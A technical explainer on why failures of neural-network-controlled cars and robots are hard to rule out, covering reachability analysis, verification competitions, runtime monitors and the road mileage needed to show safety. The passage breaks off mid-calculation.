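# Why failures of neural-network-controlled cars and robots are hard to rule out and hard to explain

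## What are neural-network-controlled cyber-physical systems, and what counts as a failure?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which computation controls physical behaviour. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, software turns the measurements into commands, and motors or brakes carry out the commands. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers as examples. The controller is the component that turns observations into actions, such as steering a car or applying torque at a robot's joint.

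Engineers traditionally designed controllers by hand, from equations that describe how the machine moves. Many now train a neural network instead, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, or weights, that a training program sets. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares the two approaches using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the car in front. At every time step, the conventional controller uses a model of how the two cars move to predict their motion a short way ahead, and picks a command accordingly. The neural version has no such model. It learns through reinforcement learning, in which a training program lets the controller try actions, scores the results and adjusts the weights. In imitation learning, the other common method, the program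 adjusts the weights until the network reproduces demonstrations by a human or an older controller.

### The closed loop

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, describe such a system with three equations, which they take from an earlier paper, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues' *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024):

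$$\dot{\xi} = f(\xi, u, env), \qquad u = g(z), \qquad z = h(\xi, env)$$

The symbol ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for the state of the system, meaning its position, its speed and the direction its wheels point. *Env* is the environment, meaning everything outside the system that can affect the run. The sensor model *h* is a function that takes the state and the environment and gives the observation *z*, such as the image a camera would record from that position. The controller *g* is a function that turns the observation into an action *u*. The function *f* takes the current state, the action and the environment and gives the rate at which the state changes (the dot over ξ means "rate of change").

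Together the equations form a closed loop. Each action changes the state, which changes the next observation, which changes the next action. A car that turns slightly late reaches a slightly different place, where its sensors record a different image. The difference can die away or grow as the loop repeats.

Because of this loop, an engineer can't usefully test a controller on a recorded stream of images. The images come from the path of an earlier run, and a controller that steers differently would have received different ones. Elimelech and colleagues therefore use a scene as the input, which consists of an environment and a starting state. A simulator then generates the observations and the path step by step. The output is the whole trajectory and the history of sensor readings along it.

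Two assumptions keep the mathematics manageable: the sensors and motors have no noise, and the starting state is fixed. The same environment therefore always produces the same trajectory, which isn't true of real cars. According to the 2024 paper, its method does not depend on these assumptions, but the cleanest results in this line of work come from the noiseless case.

### A car on an obstructed track

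The running example in both papers is a simulated car that has to drive along a winding track without hitting anything. Its state consists of its position, heading, steering angle and speed. Its sensor, a lidar, measures distances with laser light. The controller receives the lidar scan as an image, together with the current steering angle, and outputs an acceleration and a steering speed. The function *f* is a "bicycle model", a standard simplification that treats a car as if it had one front and one rear wheel.

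The environment consists of parameters and elements. Environment parameters shape the whole scene, and every scene must have them. Here they are the track's curve, its range (where it begins and ends) and its width. An environment element is an optional local item, here a circular obstacle with a position and a radius. The distinction matters later because an investigator can remove an obstacle from a scene, but not a parameter such as the track's width.

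In the 2024 experiments, the track followed the curve *y* = 0.8 sin *x* for about 15.7 units of length and was 1.6 units wide, with three obstacles of radius 0.1. The car measured 0.2 by 0.4 units and had a top speed of 0.4 units per second. Its lidar reached 2 units ahead over an arc of 144 degrees and produced an image of 100 by 50 pixels. The controller issued one command per second. The wheels could turn up to 60 degrees either way, at no more than 10 degrees per second.

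These figures show how much the loop matters, even in a toy example. At top speed, the car travels its own length between one command and the next. Turning the wheels from straight ahead to their limit takes six seconds, and in that time the car can travel 2.4 units, which is farther than its sensor reaches. An early command can therefore limit the car's routes around an obstacle that its sensor has not yet detected.

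Elimelech and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning in randomly varied simulations of this track, "until apparent convergence to the desired behavior". Training stopped when the car seemed to drive well, although nobody had shown that it would do so for every placement of obstacles. In the 2026 paper, the simulator's default controller drives on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, and the explanation algorithms run on the resulting crashes.

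The same equations can describe a robot arm that feeds a person who cannot lift a spoon. Elimelech and colleagues mention assistive robots as a target of their work but model only the car, so the right-hand column below is an illustration.

| | Car on the track | Arm that feeds a person |
|---|---|---|
| State | position, heading, steering angle, speed | joint angles and speeds, food on the spoon |
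| Observation | lidar image, current steering angle | camera image, force on the spoon |
| Action | acceleration, steering speed | torque at each joint |
| Environment parameters | curve, range and width of the track | height of the table, lighting |
| Environment elements | circular obstacles | a cup, a napkin, a hand in the way |
| Specification | reach the end zone and touch nothing | bring food to the lips and never press hard on the face |

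The person being fed is hard to model. Obstacles on the track stay where they are, but someone eating may turn away, talk or cough, sometimes because of what the arm has just done. The formalism allows the environment to change over time, but someone still has to write a model of how the person behaves.

### One network or several modules

The equations treat the controller *g* as a single function and don't specify its internal structure. Controllers in self-driving cars range between two broad designs.

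*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older design as a pipeline of modules. A perception module uses raw sensor data to detect and classify objects, mark out where the car can drive, and estimate the positions and speeds of other road users. A prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses the car's own path, and a control layer converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can debug or replace one module at a time and read the data passed between modules. If the car hits a cyclist, they can check whether the cyclist was on the perception module's list of objects.

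The weakness of a modular system is in the connections between its modules. A team may train its perception module to score well on detecting objects, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such scores may have little to do with what the planner needs. Engineers developed end-to-end systems in response. In the purest form, a single network turns sensor data into actions. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a network that maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to a driving action. The track car works this way too.

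The term "end-to-end" is ambiguous, though. Many systems described this way also learn intermediate tasks, such as detecting objects or estimating depth. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues that the term should mean training all the parts for the final driving behaviour, whatever the system's internal structure.

Companies disagree about whether to use a purely end-to-end design, in which a neural network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such networks, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told Axios that this design falls short of the safety standard it sets for an operation of its size. Waymo competes with all three, so it has an interest in making this claim. Its own system is a hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous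 Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and another, a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text), that interprets unusual scenes. The second component cannot drive alone because such models are too slow for real-time control (Waymo, 2026). Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two companies' designs are more alike than their disagreement suggests.

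The definitions that follow apply to both a pipeline and a single network, since both turn observations into actions and either can cause a crash.

### Specification, failure and failure type

A failure presupposes a standard. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid, and a failure is a run that violates it. For the track car, Elimelech and colleagues write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. With ◇ for "at some point" and □ for "at every point", it amounts to:

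$$\Diamond(\text{car inside end zone}) \;\wedge\; \Box\neg(\text{car touches obstacle}) \;\wedge\; \Box\neg(\text{car touches track shoulder})$$

A function named *status* takes a finished run and its environment and returns 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

The formula combines a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens (the car never touches an obstacle), with a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens (the car reaches the end zone). Corso and colleagues explain that one recorded collision is enough to show that the safety property does not hold, but a tester can't conclude that the liveness property has failed just because the car has not arrived yet, since it might still arrive. A tester can observe that failure if the requirement includes a deadline, as in their example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet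 of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

Failure in this sense differs from an accident. A car that stops for good halfway along the track has failed even though it hit nothing, and a car that narrowly clears every obstacle has succeeded. Whether a run counts as a failure depends on what the specification includes. If the specification for the feeding arm requires only that the spoon reach the lips, a run that spills the soup on the way counts as a success. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose where people use it.

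Specifications for robots that work with people also have to cover what the people do. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robot that hands table legs to a human partner during assembly. The person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure all have to be right before the handover.

Knowing that a run failed is often not enough, because a system can fail in many ways. In one simulated run from Elimelech and colleagues, the car crashes. With the second obstacle removed, it still crashes, but in a different way. Anyone who recorded only "failed" both times would conclude that the second obstacle had nothing to do with the original crash. Comparing complete trajectories is too strict, because even a slight change to the scene alters the path a little, so no two runs would count as the same. Elimelech and colleagues instead have the user sort failures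 into failure types, which are classes of failures that count as the same event. For the track car, two crashes belong to the same type if the car hit the same obstacle. That choice suits a question about layout. Someone studying injuries would probably group crashes by speed of impact instead, and could get different explanations for the same run.

### Verifying, testing, falsifying and explaining

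Four activities use these definitions, and people confuse them easily. Take as an example every possible placement of three obstacles on the track.

Verification, in its strict sense, is a proof that a model of the system meets its specification in all of those placements, including ones that nobody has simulated. The proof holds only for the model and within the stated bounds, so a proof for three obstacles does not cover four. Some researchers use "verification" more loosely. The 2024 paper by Elimelech and colleagues, for example, also applies it to methods that rely on repeated simulation.

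Testing means running the system on chosen cases, such as obstacle placements that represent ordinary driving, and checking each result. Falsification means searching, usually in simulation, for a case in which the system fails, and stopping when one is found. One failing placement proves that the system does not always meet its specification. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence that it does, because obstacle positions vary continuously and no number of runs can cover them all.

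Explanation begins after falsification has found a failure in simulation, or after one has happened on the road. The investigator then asks which obstacles helped cause the failure and which just happened to be there.

Engineers can also estimate the probability of failure. Corso and colleagues define this as the expected share of runs that violate the specification, given a probability distribution over disturbances from the environment. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well that distribution matches the disturbances the system actually encounters.

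A proof requires a mathematical description of how the system works internally, while testing and falsification need only its inputs and outputs, so they can be used on a black box. Corso and colleagues use "black box" both for a system whose model is unknown and for one whose model is too complex to reason about. The track car's designers trained its network themselves but chose to treat the car as a black box and study it only from the outside.

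### The claim about guarantees

To motivate their work, Elimelech and colleagues argue that modern systems are opaque, meaning that people have no usable explanation of why a network gives a particular output. They add that the systems' environments vary too much for anyone to enumerate. For both reasons, they say, engineers can often tune these systems only empirically, by training and trying them until they perform well on the cases tried. The researchers conclude that it is "impossible to fully guarantee their behavior ahead of deployment".

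In this argument, empirical tuning is a result of the other two difficulties, opacity and environment variability, so progress on either might reduce the need for it. The word "often" also allows for systems that engineers can build by other means, and "fully" allows for partial guarantees.

Other specialists list similar obstacles. Corso and colleagues cite complex learned components and environments that are hard to model, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists unpredictable physical surroundings and black-box components. The claim is a common view in the field, but these works state it in their introductions without giving measurements there to support it.

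Elimelech and colleagues then go further and call failures "inevitable", which is a different claim from saying that no guarantee is available. The lack of a guarantee is a limit on what people can prove, and a controller could still handle every placement of obstacles correctly without anyone being able to show it. The claim that some placement makes the car crash is about the controller itself, and a single example establishes it. Whether the car will crash in use also depends on which placements it meets and how often, so a controller with a known flaw might run for years without incident if the scene that triggers it never comes up.

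## Why can such a system not be proved safe before deployment?

Some of these systems can be proved safe. Researchers have proved that small neural networks keep simple simulated vehicles safe for a few seconds, starting from a narrow range of positions and speeds. Extending such proofs to a real car on a real road is much harder. Part of the difficulty is the amount of computation, which better algorithms are reducing. The rest, which faster computers don't help with, is describing in mathematics what the car must do and what kind of world it drives in.

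### How reachability analysis works

Reachability analysis aims to find the reachable set, meaning all the states that a system can enter from a given set of starting states. It follows those starting states together, whereas a simulation follows one at a time. If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Enclose the starting states in a shape that a computer can store, such as a box.
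2. Pass the shape through the network to get a range that contains every command the network could give.
3. Pass the states and commands through the equations of motion to get a new shape, which contains every state the system could be in one step later.
4. Check whether the new shape overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 and repeat until the time limit.

The exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute, so tools compute an enclosure, which contains that set and some extra states. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set, and the proof is complete. If the enclosure does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because they may all be among the extra states. A tool can therefore return a proof, a real run that violates the specification, or "unknown".

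A small example shows how much the choice of shape matters. Suppose that the state is a single number *x*, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and that each command *u* shifts it:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), \qquad u = -0.5x$$

A neural network can compute this command with two rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. One unit receives *x* and the other receives −*x*:

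$$u = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

If *x* is 0.8, the first unit gives 0.8 and the second gives 0, so *u* is −0.4 and the car moves to 0.4. Every step halves the car's distance from the centre, so a car that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 is within about 0.001 of the centre after ten steps.

The simplest form of reachability analysis, interval arithmetic, stores only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. With *x* between −1 and 1, each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, so the program correctly concludes that *u* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But when it adds the intervals for *x* and *u*, it gets −1.5 to 1.5, which is too wide. To reach 1.5, the car would have to be at 1 and receive the command +0.5, but at 1 the network always gives −0.5. The error arises because the program stores the range of *u* but not how *u* depends on *x*. The same thing happens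 at every step, so the interval grows by half each time while the true set shrinks by half.

If the edge of the lane is at 2, the interval crosses it after two steps, so the result is "unknown" even though the car never leaves the centre.

Better methods keep the link between *x* and *u*. Instead of storing two numbers for *u*, they store two straight lines that depend on *x*, one below the network's output and one above it. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) always lies between 0.5*x* and 0.5*x* + 0.5, and a similar pair of lines encloses ReLU(−*x*). Combining them gives:

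$$-0.5x - 0.25 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -0.5x + 0.25$$

When the program adds *x*, most of it cancels. The new state lies between 0.5*x* − 0.25 and 0.5*x* + 0.25, so it can't be farther than 0.75 from the centre. The enclosure is still larger than the true set, but now it shrinks.

| Step | True distance from centre, at most | Intervals | Straight-line bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
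| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 | 0.06 |

Splitting the starting range removes the remaining error. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first unit always returns *x* and the second always returns 0, so *u* is −0.5*x* and the bounds are exact. The negative half works the same way. Programs that use this strategy, called branch and bound, split the problem wherever their bounds are too loose and check each piece separately.

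When a system has several state variables, the relationships between them also matter. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that a method that stores the possible states as an upright box at every step loses these relationships, and that the box grows when the true set of possible states rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns. Their program stores boxes but can carry straight-line bounds through many time steps. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses more flexible shapes called polynomial zonotopes, which can tilt and curve to fit the true set more closely.

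### What the impossibility results mean

Splitting also takes a lot of computation. A ReLU is either "on", when it returns its input, or "off", when it returns zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network is a linear formula. The two units in the example need only two cases. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰, although many can't occur.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues introduced a program for checking ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. They also showed that deciding whether any input in a given region produces an output in a forbidden region is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed input, but nobody knows a method that finds such an input or rules one out in every case without the running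 time growing impractically fast as networks get larger. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that Sälzer and Lange later repaired some flaws in the proof, mainly in how it represented real numbers.

That result is about a network used once. In a closed loop, no algorithm solves the general problem. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as in a car that changes gear. Computer scientists have long known that reachability for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it can reach a given state. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) points out that the problem is already undecidable for machines that follow explicitly programmed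 rules, so neural networks are not the cause.

Schilling and Zimmermann proved that simple physics does not make the problem easier. In their construction, the network's output becomes the next state, with no further physics involved. The network simulates a two-counter machine, a basic computer with two counters and a list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is at zero. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether it will eventually stop.

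The network takes the current line number and the two counters as its three inputs and outputs their values after one instruction. The closed loop feeds those values back in, so the system runs the machine's whole program. If the target state is "the machine has stopped", a program that solved reachability would also solve the stopping problem, which no program can do. The construction needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state.

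Many individual systems are still easy to prove safe, because the result rules out only a single method that works for all systems. In the lane example, the car halves its distance from the centre at each step, so it never leaves the lane. The proof of the result also relies on runs of unlimited length. Schilling and Zimmermann note that, for a fixed number of steps, a ReLU network turns a set with flat sides into a finite collection of such sets. If the physics does the same, a computer can work out the exact answer, given enough time.

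When runs have no time limit, checking whether a system can fail is "semi-decidable" for a class of systems that includes simple models of adaptive cruise control. If the system can fail, a search through longer and longer runs will eventually find the failure. If it can't fail, the search may never end, so the search can't be relied on to prove the system safe.

### What the tools can prove today

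The worst-case results do not show how well tools work on realistic problems, but a yearly competition gives some evidence. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's eighth edition, in which the developers of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. These ranged from pendulums to an aircraft and a spacecraft.

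The networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The time horizons ran from 0.4 seconds for a double pendulum to 40 seconds for the spacecraft. The simulated track car of Elimelech and colleagues receives a lidar image of 5,000 pixels, more than 400 times as many inputs as any controller in the competition.

The cruise-control benchmark is the closest to ordinary driving. A car follows another in a straight line, and the car in front suddenly starts to brake. The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. Ten times per second, it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, its own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed, and it outputs an acceleration. The specification requires the distance to stay above a safe minimum for 5 seconds:

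$$D_{\text{safe}} = 10 + 1.4 \times (\text{speed of the following car})$$

The starting ranges are narrow. The lead car starts between positions 90 and 110 at a speed of 32 to 32.2, and the following car starts between positions 10 and 11 at a speed of 30 to 30.2. Neither car is accelerating. The gap therefore starts at 79 or more, while the required minimum is about 52. If the units are metres and seconds, the following car is travelling at about 108 km/h.

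All four tools proved this case, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers every combination of starting values in those ranges, but the lead car's braking command is only −2, far gentler than an emergency stop. By the benchmark's equations, the lead car is still travelling at about 23 when the 5 seconds end, and the proof doesn't cover what happens after that. It also doesn't cover a bend or a third car cutting in.

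The spacecraft benchmark shows how a tool can fail on a system that appears to work. A small craft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer. The physics is simple, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. In CORA's simulations the craft behaved well, but the report says the enclosure "explodes over time", and the result was "unknown". JuliaReach could prove the case only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved shape of the speed limit, which no other benchmark has. The craft can also start very close to the limit. At the nearest starting point the limit is about 0.403 and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% already overlaps the unsafe region.

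Whether a proof succeeds, and how long it takes, can depend heavily on the verification tool. For a small drone with four rotors, CORA proved in 33 seconds that the controller reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to prove the same thing, after splitting the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach completed the proof only when the range of starting states was 100 times narrower in each direction.

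Progress from 2025 to 2026 was modest and mainly in speed. Sasaki and colleagues found that the returning tools solved essentially the same cases as in the previous edition. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes that edition, which used the same benchmarks. As an example of the faster runs in 2026, JuliaReach cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

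New methods are still appearing, such as CLIPPER, a program that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026. It treats the network and the physics as one long calculation and applies branch and bound to both, so it can split the range of a state in the middle of a run as well as at the start. The researchers tested it on 12 cases from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER solved ten, against eight for CORA and seven for immrax, and it was usually the fastest. In four of those ten cases the specification is false, and the researchers only checked whether the program could compute the reachable set. CLIPPER proved six of the eight cases in which the specification holds. No program in the comparison solved the other two, the drone and the spacecraft. The researchers also changed the physics to move in discrete steps, so these results can't be compared directly with the competition's.

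Tools can handle much larger networks when there is no loop. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which tools check a network in isolation. Its largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, or weights, compared with about 1,800 in the cruise-control network. Some of the questions about VGGNet-16 involve changing only a single pixel, so its inclusion doesn't mean that tools can prove everything about a network of that size. But the difference between the two competitions suggests that network size is only part of the problem. The loop also makes proof harder, because the error in each enclosure carries over into the next step. The cruise-control proof covers 50 decisions, while an hour of driving at the same rate would involve 36,000.

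### No definition of a pedestrian in pixels

Even if verification tools could handle any network for any length of time, an engineer would still need a specification, and nobody has one for perception.

The specifications above are about distance, speed and angle. The cruise-control network receives the exact distance to the lead car as a number, whereas a real car has to work it out from camera, lidar or radar data. To verify the perception module that processes this data, an engineer would need a statement such as "whenever the image shows a pedestrian, the module detects one". A verification tool can use this statement only if someone defines, in terms of pixel values, which images show a pedestrian. People differ in size, clothing and posture, and they appear in the rain or half hidden behind parked cars. Engineers train networks on labelled photographs because they can't write this definition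 down.

Researchers who verify image networks therefore often settle for proving robustness around a single picture. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the verifier checks whether the network's answer for a small picture from a standard dataset can change when every pixel shifts by up to 1/255 of its range. A proof shows that the network gives the same answer for near-copies of that picture, but it gives almost no assurance about the next pedestrian the car meets, whose image will differ from the stored picture by far more.

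Another approach is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images. In a different VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A further network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verification tool checks that the estimate is close to the true value. The tool then has to consider ranges for only five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce from those ranges, but it doesn't show that those pictures include everything a real camera would record.

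A requirement stated in terms of the road instead of pixels, such as that the car must never touch a person, is easy to write. But proving that the car meets it requires the sensor model *h* from the closed-loop equations. For a camera, *h* would have to produce the right image for every person in every position and light. The engineer would therefore still have to define what a pedestrian looks like, but in the model instead of the specification.

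In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the system's estimate of its state equals the true state plus an error within known bounds. They then check the controller against the worst errors in that range, without modelling images. In one test case, an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway at 5 metres per second, and a network estimates its position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing. Lin and colleagues argue that the assumption does not make the method less general, because one can always choose bounds wide enough to contain every error that occurs in use, although wider bounds make the analysis more pessimistic.

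Bounding the perception error works well for a quantity such as the distance from a centre line. It is much less useful when a perception module misses a pedestrian completely, because there is no estimate of the pedestrian's position to which the bound could apply. A bound wide enough to allow for a person anywhere on the road would prevent the car from driving on any road.

### A proof about a model

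Computing power also can't guarantee that the model matches the world, because a proof is about equations that someone has to choose.

In the competition's single pendulum problem, whether the controller meets its requirement depends on how the model treats time. The controller has to bring the pendulum's angle below 1 within half a second and keep it there for another half second. In the standard version, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and three tools proved that the controller succeeds. The developers of immrax modelled a network that updates continuously, and in that version the controller fails from some starting states. It also fails in the version that Akinwande and colleagues used, in which the pendulum itself moves in jumps of 0.05 seconds. All three versions use the same network and requirement. The gaps between a model and a real car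 are larger than these differences in timing, because tyres wear, brakes heat up and roads ice over.

Engineers can allow for such gaps by adding a bounded disturbance to the equations. One of the competition's vehicle benchmarks does this, with an error in the acceleration of at most 0.0001. Wider bounds make the proof more relevant to the real vehicle, but they also enlarge the enclosure, so more cases end in "unknown". The behavior of other road users is harder to bound. The cruise-control proof assumes a particular braking command, which engineers could replace with a range. But if the model allows the lead car to do anything, including stopping instantly, no following car can be safe at a normal distance. Engineers therefore have to assume some limit on how badly others behave, based on evidence from traffic rather than mathematics. *Why does a well-tuned controller still fail unexpectedly?*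 is partly about what happens when such assumptions stop holding.

### Designing systems that are easier to prove safe

Researchers have responded by changing the system so that less of it needs a difficult proof.

One option is to train the network to be easier to verify. The competition's navigation benchmark tests this with two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The task is to drive a small robot around an obstacle to a goal within 6 seconds. One controller was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, the robust controller, was trained on sets of states instead of single states, with its weights adjusted so that it behaved well across each whole set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one,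 and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

A speed-up of about 180 times from training alone suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how engineers currently train networks. But the test involved four state variables and one fixed obstacle, so it doesn't establish how far the benefit extends to larger systems. The speed-up also doesn't address the problems of specification and modelling, since the robot received its exact position.

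Another option is to look for a certificate, a function whose existence proves that the system is safe. In the lane example, the distance from the centre, |*x*|, is a certificate. Each step halves it, so a car that starts within 1 of the centre stays within 1. This one-line proof covers any number of steps, while the interval calculation failed after two.

Certificates for complicated systems are difficult to find by hand. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train a neural network to serve as the certificate. The network is trained on sample states from the model until it meets the required conditions on those samples. A solver then uses the full equations to check whether the conditions hold for every state, and the two steps repeat as needed. Researchers can also train the controller at the same time, so that the controller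 and certificate fit each other.

The proof is as strong as any other, because it rests on the solver's check and not on the training. But the check is a hard problem, and current examples are small. VNN-COMP's benchmark of neural certificates for control systems uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A failed search doesn't prove that a system is unsafe, since there may be a certificate that the method didn't find. The check also requires a fully known model, which we don't have for a car in traffic. Abate acknowledges that the parameters of real systems are often known only roughly and that AI components may be available only as black boxes.

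The third approach is used when nobody can verify the main controller. Engineers add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the system while it operates, and a simpler fallback controller that they can verify. A car's fallback might only brake in its lane. The neural network drives until the car is about to enter a state from which the fallback could not bring it to safety. The monitor then switches control to the fallback. The neural network can be of any size and complexity, however opaque, because the proof depends only on the monitor and the fallback.

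Reachability analysis can supply the boundary at which the monitor must act. The method Lin and colleagues build on computes all the states from which some disturbance could force a failure whatever the controller does. A system that starts outside this region stays safe against every disturbance in the model if it switches to the best avoiding action whenever it reaches the boundary. Lin and colleagues stress that this guarantee assumes the controller knows the system's true state.

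If the error is bounded, engineers can add a margin. In the cruise-control example, the required gap at a speed of 30 is 52, so if the distance estimate can be wrong by up to 5, the monitor has to act when the measured gap falls to 57. Lin and colleagues note that some certificate methods use error bounds similarly, but that a suitable certificate may not exist if the bound is too large.

The monitor cannot catch a missed object if it relies on the same perception module as the main controller. If that module fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor calculates that the road is clear and does not intervene. A separate sensor for the monitor, such as a radar that can trigger the brakes, helps as long as the two sensors fail in different circumstances. Engineers then need to know how often both sensors miss the same person, which they can learn only by measurement.

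## Why can road testing not cover the situations a car will meet?

The most direct way to measure how often a car fails is to drive it on public roads and count the failures. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, and their record is good evidence that they crash less often than human drivers on the same streets. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, or about how the cars will perform in unfamiliar cities or with future software. A fleet cannot encounter every possible scene, and the worst outcomes are so rare that measuring their rate can take billions of miles of driving.

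### Counting the scenes

Even a crude description of traffic produces an unmanageable number of scenes. Suppose there are 10 road layouts, 5 kinds of weather and 4 kinds of light, which gives 200 settings. Each other road user is a car, lorry, cyclist or pedestrian, starts in one of 10 places, and begins one of 5 manoeuvres at one of 10 moments. That gives 4 × 10 × 5 × 10 = 2,000 possibilities for each road user.

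| Other road users | Different scenes | Time to drive each one once, at 10 seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 46 days |
| 2 | 400 million | 127 years |
| 3 | 270 billion | 85,000 years |
| 4 | 130 trillion | 42 million years |

A busy junction has many more than four road users, and ten starting places is a very coarse grid. Halving the spacing between places and between moments gives each road user four times as many combinations of place and moment, so a scene with three road users has 64 times as many versions. Even the finer grid leaves gaps, because positions and speeds vary continuously.

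Most of these scenes don't need their own test. A pedestrian walking away behind the car rarely matters, and two scenes that differ by a few centimetres usually end the same way. But to group scenes safely, testers have to know which differences affect the controller's behaviour, and nobody can read that from a neural network's weights. Testers therefore run the car in ordinary traffic and estimate how often it fails. This works well for estimating the average failure rate, because common scenes turn up often and rare ones seldom, as they will in use.

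### How many miles without a death?

Suppose that deaths occur independently of each other, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then about $e^{-\lambda n}$. To rule out a rate of λ or higher with 95% confidence, the car has to drive so far that, at that rate, it would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

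*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads. The report used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

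The answer has hardly changed since. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. At that rate, the requirement is 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million. But a single quarter is a poor guide to a whole year, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the first six months.

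A clean record of this length would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose the car really is 20% safer, and call *M* the number of deaths expected over some distance at the human rate. The car's own expected number is 0.8*M*, but the actual count varies by chance, typically by about the square root of that number. Over 272 million miles, the comparison would be between 3 expected deaths and 2.4, which no count could tell apart. For the gap to stand out from chance at 95% confidence, it has to be about 1.645 times the typical variation:

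$$0.2M = 1.645\sqrt{0.8M} \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \approx 54$$

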